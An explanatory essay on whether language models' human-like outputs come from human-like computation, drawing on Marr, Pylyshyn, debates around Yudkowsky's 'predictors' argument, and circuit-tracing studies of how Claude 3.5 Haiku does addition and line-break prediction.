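# Human-like language model outputs produced by inhuman internal computation

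## Simulated characters, the models behind them, and what "the same computation" means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, write text that often reads as though a person had reasoned their way to it. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer to 36 + 59 and produced an explanation that described adding the ones and carrying the one, as children learn to do. Researchers who traced the model's internal activity found that it had instead made a rough estimate of the sum and, in parallel, an exact calculation of the last digit.

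Whether this makes the arithmetic inhuman depends on what has to match for two systems to count as doing the same computation. It also depends on whether the question is about the trained network or the character whose words it generates.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short strings of digits. Given some text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A simple procedure then picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay. Each run of the network is called a forward pass.

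At the start of a forward pass, the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers combine attention with a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For example, when the network has to continue "25 × 16 =", attention can bring over what earlier layers computed at the positions of 25 and 16. The MLP then works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, small units that each take a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and, depending on the result, add more or less of a fixed pattern to the vector. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

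A model has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass allows only a limited number of steps in sequence, although each layer can run an enormous number of operations in parallel. If the model replies "400" straight away, it has to complete the whole multiplication within those steps, whereas a person with pencil and paper can take as many steps as necessary.

All of this depends on the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers. In the first and longest phase of training, called pretraining, the network receives passages from books, websites and computer code and predicts each next token. The penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* = 0.99. Training changes the parameters little by little to lower the average penalty, which depends only on these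 probabilities and not on how the network computed them.

A network may still have to do a good deal to keep its penalties low. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. They write that continuing the text requires understanding the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication. Strictly, it requires only some method of getting the digits right, which need not be that algorithm.

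In the second phase, post-training, developers train the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or mistaken ones less likely.

### The predictor and the character

The text this process produces usually has a speaker. Marks and colleagues show a story that the pretrained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. We can sensibly say that David is ambitious and puts his own career first. We can't infer anything from this about the network's ambitions, because it could just as well continue another story in which David is generous.

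The predictor is the trained network, which assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The simulated character, also called a simulacrum or persona, is the speaker or author whose words the predictor generates. In 2022, writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, began to call such networks simulators and compared them to the laws of physics. Those laws have no goals, but they govern animals that have goals as well as rocks. Similarly, one predictor can generate the words of a physicist, a liar or a bad speller. It can also generate a train timetable, or several people quarrelling in one scene.

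Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant in a chat is also a character, and that post-training mostly refines the network's model of that character's knowledge, manners, preferences and sense of humour. They think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, much as one does to David, but are more doubtful about ascribing them to the network.

It is unclear how far a post-trained network remains only a predictor, and their own observations include evidence on both sides. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem. A network trained purely on prediction might do the same. In another test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will ask for help with a harmless probability problem if a coin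 lands heads, and with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. The network continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, while the pretrained version typically put both near 50 per cent across variants of the test. Since the user is the one reporting the result, the Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that the Assistant was not speaking. Calling the network a "predictor" therefore does not imply that it still only predicts after post-training.

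The distinction also matters for errors. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be ignorant, or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues hypothesize that many of chatbots' odder mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, resemble the second case: the Assistant is meant to be competent, but the network lacks the ability to portray it that way. A similar distinction applies to correct answers. When a detective in a novel multiplies two numbers in her head, the author supplied the product and may have used a calculator. Similarly, the Assistant says "I carried the one" when explaining 36 + 59, while the predictor uses parallel estimates.

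### Three levels of description

Cognitive science already has a vocabulary for comparing the two. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires being able to describe it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr explained why by showing that shoppers' expectations of a bill together define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two separate piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price.

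The middle level describes how the machine does it, including how it represents the numbers and what algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it applies to them. Cash registers usually represent numbers in decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column exceeds nine. The representation affects which tasks are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two are easy to spot in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals.

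The bottom level is the physical device, whether gears, transistors or nerve cells. Marr observed that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be running the same algorithm as the cash register, on very different hardware. He also mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe using a standard unbeatable algorithm.

### Same answers, different algorithms

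The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used the distinction between Marr's top two levels as a test for theories of the mind. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it only reproduces the person's outputs for given inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also captures the algorithm that produces those outputs.

Long multiplication finds 25 × 16 by splitting 16 into 6 and 10, working out 25 × 6 = 150 and 25 × 10 = 250, and adding them to get 400. Another method doubles one number while halving the other, so 25 × 16 becomes 50 × 8, then 100 × 4, which is 400. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which method produced it. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs and each intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart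 in the other, in the same order. These two methods are not strongly equivalent, because the partial products 150 and 250 have no counterparts in the doubling method.

Buller adds that if one algorithm computes a function, so do indefinitely many others. He discusses an imaginary computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for 6. One rule that fits is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*. A second rule ends in + (2*n* − *n*) instead of + *n*. The second rule takes an extra doubling and subtraction each time, but the two agree on every input, so no one can tell from the outputs alone which one the computer follows.

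In practice, the outputs of two methods differ because people and machines make mistakes and take time. A child working out 25 × 16 who forgets to carry the 3 in 25 × 6 writes 120 and ends with 370 instead of 400. The doubling method has no such step, but 15 does not halve evenly, so someone who uses it for 25 × 15 and drops the remainder works out 50 × 7 and gets 350 instead of 375. Marr wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used this kind of evidence to reject his own first theory of how the two eyes' images combine.

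Pylyshyn also distinguished the algorithm from what he called the functional architecture, the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. He noted that ordinary computers do arithmetic quite differently from the way schools teach it because they have different basic operations. A computer that stores 25 as 11001 can multiply it by 16 in a single operation by shifting the digits four places to the left, which gives 110010000, or 400. A schoolchild can do something similar only when multiplying by ten.

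Strong equivalence in the full sense requires the same algorithm and the same functional architecture. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, the psychologists Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) consider this too strict a standard for a transformer, which they think is unlikely to run the algorithm of a human brain. They also point out that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only weak equivalence. They propose an intermediate standard based on broad features of problem-solving, such as trying, failing and revising. A system could meet this standard while doing its arithmetic in a way no person would recognise, so the standard does not test whether a model adds 36 and 59 as a person would. The claim that simulated characters are "human-level" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to their answers or to the process behind them.

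"Inhuman" therefore describes Marr's middle level, the steps a system follows. A calculation done in silicon is not necessarily inhuman, since the cash register may add exactly as the child does. The word also implies nothing about consciousness. Two systems could follow the same steps whether or not either is conscious, and a conscious being could use a method no human has ever used.

To compare a network's computation with a human's, we also have to choose which human process to use. The method taught in school is easy to write down, but people don't always follow it, and they have little access to what their brains do instead. Pylyshyn describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few items and then say whether a test item was among them. Their answers slowed steadily as the list grew, by the same amount per item whether or not the test item was on the list.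 This suggests that they searched the entire list every time, even after finding a match, though they felt as if they weren't searching. So we may not be able to judge whether a network resembles the brain by checking whether it uses the method taught in school.

### How researchers look inside a network

Psychologists mostly have to infer the algorithm a person uses from response times, errors and spoken reports. Buller argues that such evidence can settle little unless the steps of an algorithm correspond to regular types of brain state, and that mental procedures therefore have to be studied together with the brain. Researchers have an advantage with a language model, because with access to the network they can record every number in a forward pass and change any of them.

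Recording a network's activity makes probing possible. Suppose researchers suspect that a network that answers 25 × 16 computes the partial product 150 on the way, as in long multiplication. They run the network on many multiplications, save its activity at some layer, and train a probe, a simple classifier, to read the partial product from that activity. If the probe does well on new multiplications, information about the partial product is present at that layer, but the network may not use it. The activity also contains the 25 and the 16, so a flexible enough probe might do some of the multiplying itself.

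An intervention tests whether the network uses a value encoded in its activity. The researcher changes the activity during the forward pass, for instance so that it encodes 160 instead of 150, and lets the remaining layers run. If the network adds that partial product to 250, its answer should change from 400 to 410. In a cruder intervention, ablation, the researcher switches off part of the network or replaces its activity with an average, then checks what is missing from the output.

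Work on simulated characters has used both kinds of evidence. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on features, which are directions in a network's activity that respond to an identifiable property of the text. Certain features were strongly active on passages in which people were sarcastic, secretive or flattering. This showed only that the network detected these traits. When the experimenters injected the same features during a chat, the Assistant showed the corresponding trait, so the features could also drive its behaviour.

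Interventions can mislead too. Switching off a component may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the damage to the output reveals little about what the component usually does. If the output stays the same, another part of the network may have compensated for its loss.

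## Why predicting human text need not mean thinking like a human

Some writers on AI alignment have argued that we shouldn't expect a language model to compute as people do. They reason from how developers train these models, without looking inside any particular network.

1. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions, whatever computation produces them.
2. Many different algorithms can predict the same text equally well.
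3. A network has different resources from a brain, so an algorithm that is easy for one may be difficult for the other.
4. Training therefore does not favour the human algorithm as such. A network will learn it only where it is also a good way for that network to predict.

If long multiplication is the easiest way for a network to predict the digits after "347 × 28 =", training may well produce that method, but only because it is easiest for the network, not because humans use it.

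The claim about many algorithms is Buller's point applied to text. It is weak on its own because most of the alternatives are pointless variations, like his rule with an extra doubling and subtraction. The argument requires alternatives that a network could learn and that would work at least as well for it as the human method, so it depends mostly on the claim about resources.

### What the writer does and what the predictor has to do

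In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that a GPT (generative pretrained transformer) faces a different task from the people whose text it predicts. He was mainly answering the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. But he also argued that because predicting human text is different from being human, and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

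One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. The predictor is given 8633 first and has to find its factors, which for large primes is vastly harder than multiplying. Writing the line and predicting it therefore require different computations. Similarly, a person asked to invent nonsense words can say anything, but a predictor has to work out which nonsense that person will invent. Yudkowsky adds that when your brain predicts how a flint hand-axe will chip, it doesn't mostly work like a hand-axe.

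These examples show what a perfect predictor would need. Yudkowsky says that GPTs won't factor large numbers, and a network that can't factor them will spread its probability over many plausible digits. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that we can infer very little about what a system ends up doing from what training would ideally reward. Similarly, we can't learn much about the minds of people who try to predict winning lottery numbers from the method that would succeed.

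Kulveit also pointed out that copying a person's method is sometimes the simplest way to predict what they will write. Suppose a child always forgets to carry and writes 36 + 59 = 85. The simplest way to predict the child's other answers is to add without carrying. This fits the argument's conclusion, which allows human methods wherever they also work well for the network, but Kulveit's point means that human text may contain many such cases.

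### More thought than fits in a forward pass

An author can spend an hour on one paragraph, trying several openings and looking up a figure, but usually only the finished paragraph ends up in the training data. The network has to predict each token in a single forward pass, even when the author's choice depended on a long calculation that isn't in the text. Yudkowsky put the number of serial steps available to GPT-4 at 200, or however many layers it had.

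Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this limit more precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a network as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. Depth can be small even when the number of operations is large. Someone who adds 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total needs 1,023 additions in sequence. A circuit can add 512 pairs at once, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after ten rounds.

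They calculated that the largest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, can perform at most 11,662 operations in sequence between one token and the next. This figure is much higher than Yudkowsky's because every layer contains many elementary operations in sequence. Doubling the length of the text gives the network far more to process in parallel but adds only 20 operations to the maximum.

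*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes this limit in small transformers that learned to combine long sequences of operations, much like working out the final order of cards after a list of shuffles. When the networks could write out intermediate steps, they gave the right answer at every length. Without written steps, their accuracy fell to the theoretical maximum for a shallow computation once the list was too long for their depth.

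Some newer designs loosen the limit. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of OpenAI's Astra model is a looped transformer, which sends its internal vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. It can therefore take more steps than its number of distinct layers suggests. The difference so far seems modest. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They also found that depth has grown slowly in models whose parameters are public. This part of the argument would be much weaker for networks that passed their internal states from token to token, because their computation could be much deeper.

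The mismatch also applies only to long trains of thought. People can rap or make conversation without drafting anything, as Kulveit pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky. A two-digit addition with one carry takes few enough steps that it should fit easily in a forward pass, so the depth limit can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by parallel routes. At most, an architecture that does thousands of things at once can run such routes with little extra computation.

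### Shortcuts that training finds

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied what a transformer does when a process has more steps than the network has layers. They used simple machines with a fixed number of states, whose state can change with each input. For example, at each of 1,000 moments someone either presses a lamp's push-button or leaves it alone, and the task is to say whether the lamp is on.

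A person would probably follow the lamp through each change. A transformer can do it in one layer, where attention adds up all the presses at once and the MLP checks whether the total is odd or even. For more complicated machines, a network can combine the effects of neighbouring inputs, then combine those results, as in the pairwise addition of 1,024 numbers. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any such machine in this way, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

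A proof that shortcuts exist does not imply that training will find them, so the researchers also trained shallow transformers on a wide variety of these problems. The networks learned to give the right states, although they had too few layers to process the inputs one at a time. Their solutions were brittle and did poorly on sequences longer than those in training. When the researchers instead trained transformers to write out the successive states, with a bias towards recent ones, the networks could learn the step-by-step method.

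This is good evidence for the claim about resources. The process that generated the data ran one step at a time, but networks given ordinary training predicted its results by some shallower method. However, the networks were small and the problems were artificial. Human text also often includes the intermediate steps, as in a worked solution, so it could push a network towards the step-by-step method, as the written-out states did.

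### Aliens, brain scans and program logs

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a post from May 2023, uses three thought experiments to argue that a system can predict a process well without resembling it in structure. The author limits this claim to predicting the next token or next few tokens, and does not address models that reason at length in writing.

Suppose that aliens train a transformer on their own civilisation's internet. Would it think like the aliens, or like a GPT that we have trained on ours? The two models share an architecture and a training method, and differ only in who wrote their training text. Each model should resemble its own writers if the writers' minds determine how a model computes, but the models should resemble each other more than their writers if the architecture and training method do. The author leaves the question open, and allows that humans, aliens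 and both models might all think alike.

In a variation, a model is trained on both human and alien text, with no translations between them. It might still be able to translate. The author compares this with a demonstration in which the linguist Daniel Everett begins to speak and translate a language new to him by working with one of its speakers, with no shared language. Everett learns by interacting with the speaker, while the model would have only the two bodies of text, so even if both could translate, they would have learned very differently.

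In the next case, a model trains on brain scans, cut into chunks like tokens, and predicts the next chunk. The author considers it more accurate to call ordinary text a log of human thoughts than to say, as people sometimes do, that GPTs learn from the thoughts themselves. Using scans removes the gap between the thought and the log, so the case tests whether better data about human thinking would be enough to produce human thinking in a model. The author thinks such a model might mimic people better than current ones do, but leaves open how closely it would resemble a brain.

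A model trained to predict brain scans might resemble human thinking more closely. If detailed scans of someone working out 25 × 16 showed the partial products 150 and 250, the model would have to predict those as well as the 400. Its outputs would then match the intermediate states of long multiplication in order, which is close to what Buller's strong equivalence requires. Even so, the model could use some other method to get from each scan to the next. Real scans would constrain it much less, because functional MRI measures slow changes in blood oxygen and misses most of what individual neurons do.

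Finally, the author imagines a GPT trained only on the logs and other text output of computer programs. One way to predict the next line of a new log is to work out from a few lines which program produced them, then run that program, mentally or on a computer. Another is to remember a great many logs and fill in the next line by analogy. The author guesses that a GPT would do something closer to the second, though its early layers might conceivably model the program and its later layers run a few steps of it. Because no human mind produces the data, intuitions about human thought don't interfere when we ask whether a predictor copies its source. There is also more than one way to run a program. A programmer who works through Python code in her head gets the same output as a computer without translating the code into machine instructions.

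In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. It predicted the orbits accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further, on a small amount of data, to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had been using Newtonian mechanics should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the set of solar systems it came from. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules rather than one law.

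Their test measures how a network adapts to a new task, so it gives only indirect evidence of how the network predicted the orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear. It describes the failure as a result of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to learn some solutions rather than others. If so, a transformer with a different inductive bias might learn something closer to Newton's law from the same orbits.

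### Is the task harder, or only different?

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay mostly disputed his claim that predicting internet text is harder than being human. Kulveit thought this compared two different kinds of thing, because being human is not a task like predicting text unless one specifies what the human must do and how well. If the task is to predict the signals from one's own eyes, it has no upper limit either, and doing it perfectly would require understanding practically everything in the observable universe.

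Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve a GPT's task. Another commenter defended this reading, arguing that the sentence makes sense if "being an actual human" means having human-level ability. It then means that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond that level. But a later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when criticized. The reviewer also noted that if the conclusion is that GPTs think differently from people, what should matter is whether the task is different, not whether it is harder.

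The reviewer is right, and another reply to Yudkowsky, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, shows why we can learn little about a system from the difficulty of a task it performs imperfectly. He imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random will win a third of the time. The argument about human-like thinking is therefore better without the claim that the task is harder, and can rest on the differences in task and resources.

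### Might good algorithms converge?

The differences between how brains and language models learn may be smaller than they look. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points to predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, a similar kind of training shaped both brains and language models. But a training goal is different from the algorithm it produces. As the essay notes, evolution selected people for reproduction, but nobody thinks about reproduction while doing a maths problem.

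This last point supports the argument as much as it undermines it, because we can't infer from next-token training whether a model has ordinary reasoning. The essay goes further and suggests that above their strange low-level codes, both people and models do normal thinking, such as carrying the one. That turned out to be wrong, at least for how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition.

The problems themselves might also lead all very capable systems to similar methods. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* concedes in a footnote that there are fewer ways to be right than to be wrong. One commenter thought that studies comparing language models with brain recordings already pointed to such convergence. But reaching correct answers doesn't by itself require similar methods, since long multiplication and repeated doubling both give 400 for 25 × 16. The systems would also need similar constraints,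 and they differ in at least one, depth.

Christiano suggested a more direct route to human-like methods. He agreed that GPTs probably think in ways very unlike humans, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a person would say. Suppose a model forecasts the news better when it predicts a person reasoning aloud about events than when it predicts the outcome directly. Part of its ability would then come from useful steps copied from people, which would lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people. He thought the extent to which this happens was an empirical question, at least until models become far more capable.

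No one has therefore shown enough to justify Yudkowsky's word "surprising". That would require knowing how many of the algorithms a network could learn resemble ours, and how strongly training favours them. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* makes a more cautious argument than its title suggests. Its thought experiments are meant to show only that human-like output does not imply human-like cognition, not that future models will lack it. They do show this. A network that predicts human text well may use human methods for one task and quite different ones for another, and we can only find out which by studying actual networks.

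## Two traced cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku: adding numbers and breaking lines

Some of the most detailed evidence about actual networks comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how it handled a range of short prompts, including 36 + 59. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. Later that year, an overlapping team worked out how the same model predicts where a line of text will end.

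### From neurons to attribution graphs

A network's own neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained substitute units, also called features, to reproduce the output of the network's MLPs from the same input, with a penalty for having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The researchers then labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them.

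Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model that is easier to read than the original but only approximates it. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever activity the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones. The corrected replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but possibly by different steps.

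With attention fixed in this way, a feature with activity *a* contributes *a* × *w* to the input of a second feature, where *w* is the weight of the connection between them. The second feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and the contributions as edges, leading from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the explanation. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand according to their roles.

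The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers test it by suppressing or injecting groups of features in the original network and checking whether the results match the graph. They give most weight to changes in the network's answer, because some effects on other features follow automatically from how they intervene.

### Adding 36 and 59

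The prompt was "calc: 36+59=", which the network correctly continued with 95. The graph shows two main pathways running in parallel.

One pathway works with approximate sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway works with exact last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It is called a lookup feature because it works like an entry in an addition table, and it feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two pathways raise the score of 95 above those of other possible answers. The graph also contains a pathway of intermediate precision and features that only indicate that the text is about numbers.

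An estimate of 92 can help to produce the exact answer, 95, when it is combined with the correct last digit. Suppose, to simplify, that the network outputs the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. The closest to 92 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, and an estimate of 101 would lead to 105. The real network has no such sharp cut-off, since each pathway raises the scores of many numbers to different degrees, but an estimate that is too far off would still favour the wrong number ending in 5.

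Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so its estimates are evidently good enough for numbers of this size. The 18-layer model, whose features are similar but less precise, got 98.6 per cent right. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the lower precision may explain its mistakes.

In column addition, you first add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. You can't find the tens digit until you've added the ones, because the answer is 85 without the carry and 95 with it. In the traced network, the rough estimate determines which it is. The estimate doesn't depend on the result of the last-digit pathway, so both can run at once.

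The two methods share a step, since people memorise that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and the network has evidently memorised it too. But column addition has no counterpart to "near 92", and the published graph doesn't show a carried 1, even though the Assistant mentions one when explaining the answer. The methods are therefore not strongly equivalent in Buller's sense.

The lookup step also reflects the network's basic operations. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. A feature that received one contribution from each digit and had to detect sums of 5 would need to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four digits in the same positions, so the totals for these two sums, added together, equal the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 added together. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 +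 4 must exceed it too, and the feature would wrongly become active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step between detecting the separate numbers and detecting their sum, and the lookup features provide it. This illustrates Pylyshyn's point that a system's basic operations affect which algorithms it uses.

### Checking the pathways

Features are easy to mislabel. When the researchers looked only at examples of ordinary text, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. Addition let them check such labels thoroughly. They ran the network on all 10,000 sums and plotted each feature's activity on a 100-by-100 grid, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because 36 + 56, 46 + 46 and 56 + 36 all lie on one diagonal. A feature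 that depends only on the size of one number appears as a stripe. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 appears as regularly spaced points, because it is active for 16 + 29 and 46 + 79 as well as 36 + 59.

The researchers then intervened on the original network. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disabled the last-digit pathway but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. The network confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes weakened the estimate but not the last-digit pathway. This is good evidence that the pathways are largely separate and that the network uses both.

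The results don't fit the graph perfectly. If suppressing the 6 makes the network add 9 to itself, suppressing the 9 should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. They also reversed the features' activity instead of setting it to zero, because zeroing often wasn't enough to change an answer in their experiments. They suspect their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly, so other parts of the network may well contribute to the sum.

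A graph covers only one prompt, so the method might have been specific to 36 + 59. The researchers therefore examined the fixed connections between all the features that were active across the 10,000 sums. They found the same general arrangement, in which features for individual numbers feed into lookup features, which feed into features for the sum. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 7 and 8 and for 6 and 9. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

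### Addition in citations and star tables

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no addition problem, such as a table of astronomical measurements. A measurement period begins at minute 6, and earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the network predicts that this one ends at minute 45.

In one prompt, a list of references includes an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the network has to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960 with one volume a year, so adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. In the graph for this prediction, Lindsey and colleagues found five kinds of features that also appear in the graph for the plain arithmetic problem. They also found features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When they replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted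 year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the network is adding.

The writer of that reference presumably copied the year from the article, but the network had only the preceding text and had to work the year out. Writing the line required a different computation from predicting it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the prime factors.

These cases are also evidence that the network hasn't simply memorised that "95" follows "36+59=". It can apply the same arithmetic to quite different material, as a person can use addition on a shopping bill or a calendar. The researchers don't know how the network recognises that these texts call for addition, or how it picks the numbers to add.

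The network can also use addition as one step of a longer problem, as when it correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, which would be wrong here. But when features that respond to this type of expression are active, the 4 + 5 features also activate later features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. People are taught in school to work out the brackets first too, so the network's steps match theirs at this coarser scale, even if it doesn't compute the 9 in the same way.

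### Counting characters to predict a line break

Many emails, court rulings and code files have a maximum line width. To predict such text well, a network has to predict where the lines end. A person writing a birthday card can see when there is no room for another word. The network receives only numbers that stand for tokens, and these don't indicate how many characters a token has or where the edge of the page is.

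*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines. In its main example, a passage has lines of at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, making 51, so the network should predict a line break first. If the passage describes element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it needs only four characters with its space. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the network placed line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

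The attribution graph for the aluminum example contains features for the number of characters so far, the width of the previous line, the number of characters remaining and the likely next word. Anyone planning the task on paper would probably list the same quantities, but the network represents and compares them in a less familiar way.

To see how the network represents the character count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activity at each count from 1 to 150. The resulting 150 points lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions, a little like a spiral. The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for high counts were very long, while giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

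A simple probe recovered the count almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.985 out of a maximum of 1. This showed that the count was present but not what form it took, although such a close fit could easily have suggested that the count lay along a straight line.

Ten features cover the curve in overlapping sections. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The sections widen as the count increases, so the network represents large counts less precisely. The researchers note that animal brains represent numbers similarly, and they compare the features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. So a method that no person would deliberately use may still have something in common with what brains do.

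The network estimates its character count rather than going through the characters one by one. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attending to earlier positions, and five heads in the first layer do much of the counting. Gurnee and colleagues describe one in detail. For roughly the first four tokens of a line, it attends to the last line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. After that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. When it no longer attends to the line break at all, its output favours about 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each, adjusted up or down if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. The other heads make similar estimates at different distances from the line break. The network adds the heads' outputs together, and heads in the next layer refine the result.

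### Comparing the count with the line width

The network stores the width of the previous line at the position of the line break. It finds the space remaining through attention rather than by subtracting the current count from that width. An attention head compares a vector from the current position with vectors from earlier positions and attends most to those that match best. Some heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for line width, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. For instance, if a count of 45 matches a width of 50, the head attends strongly to the previous line break when about five characters remain. The same rotation works for lines of any width.

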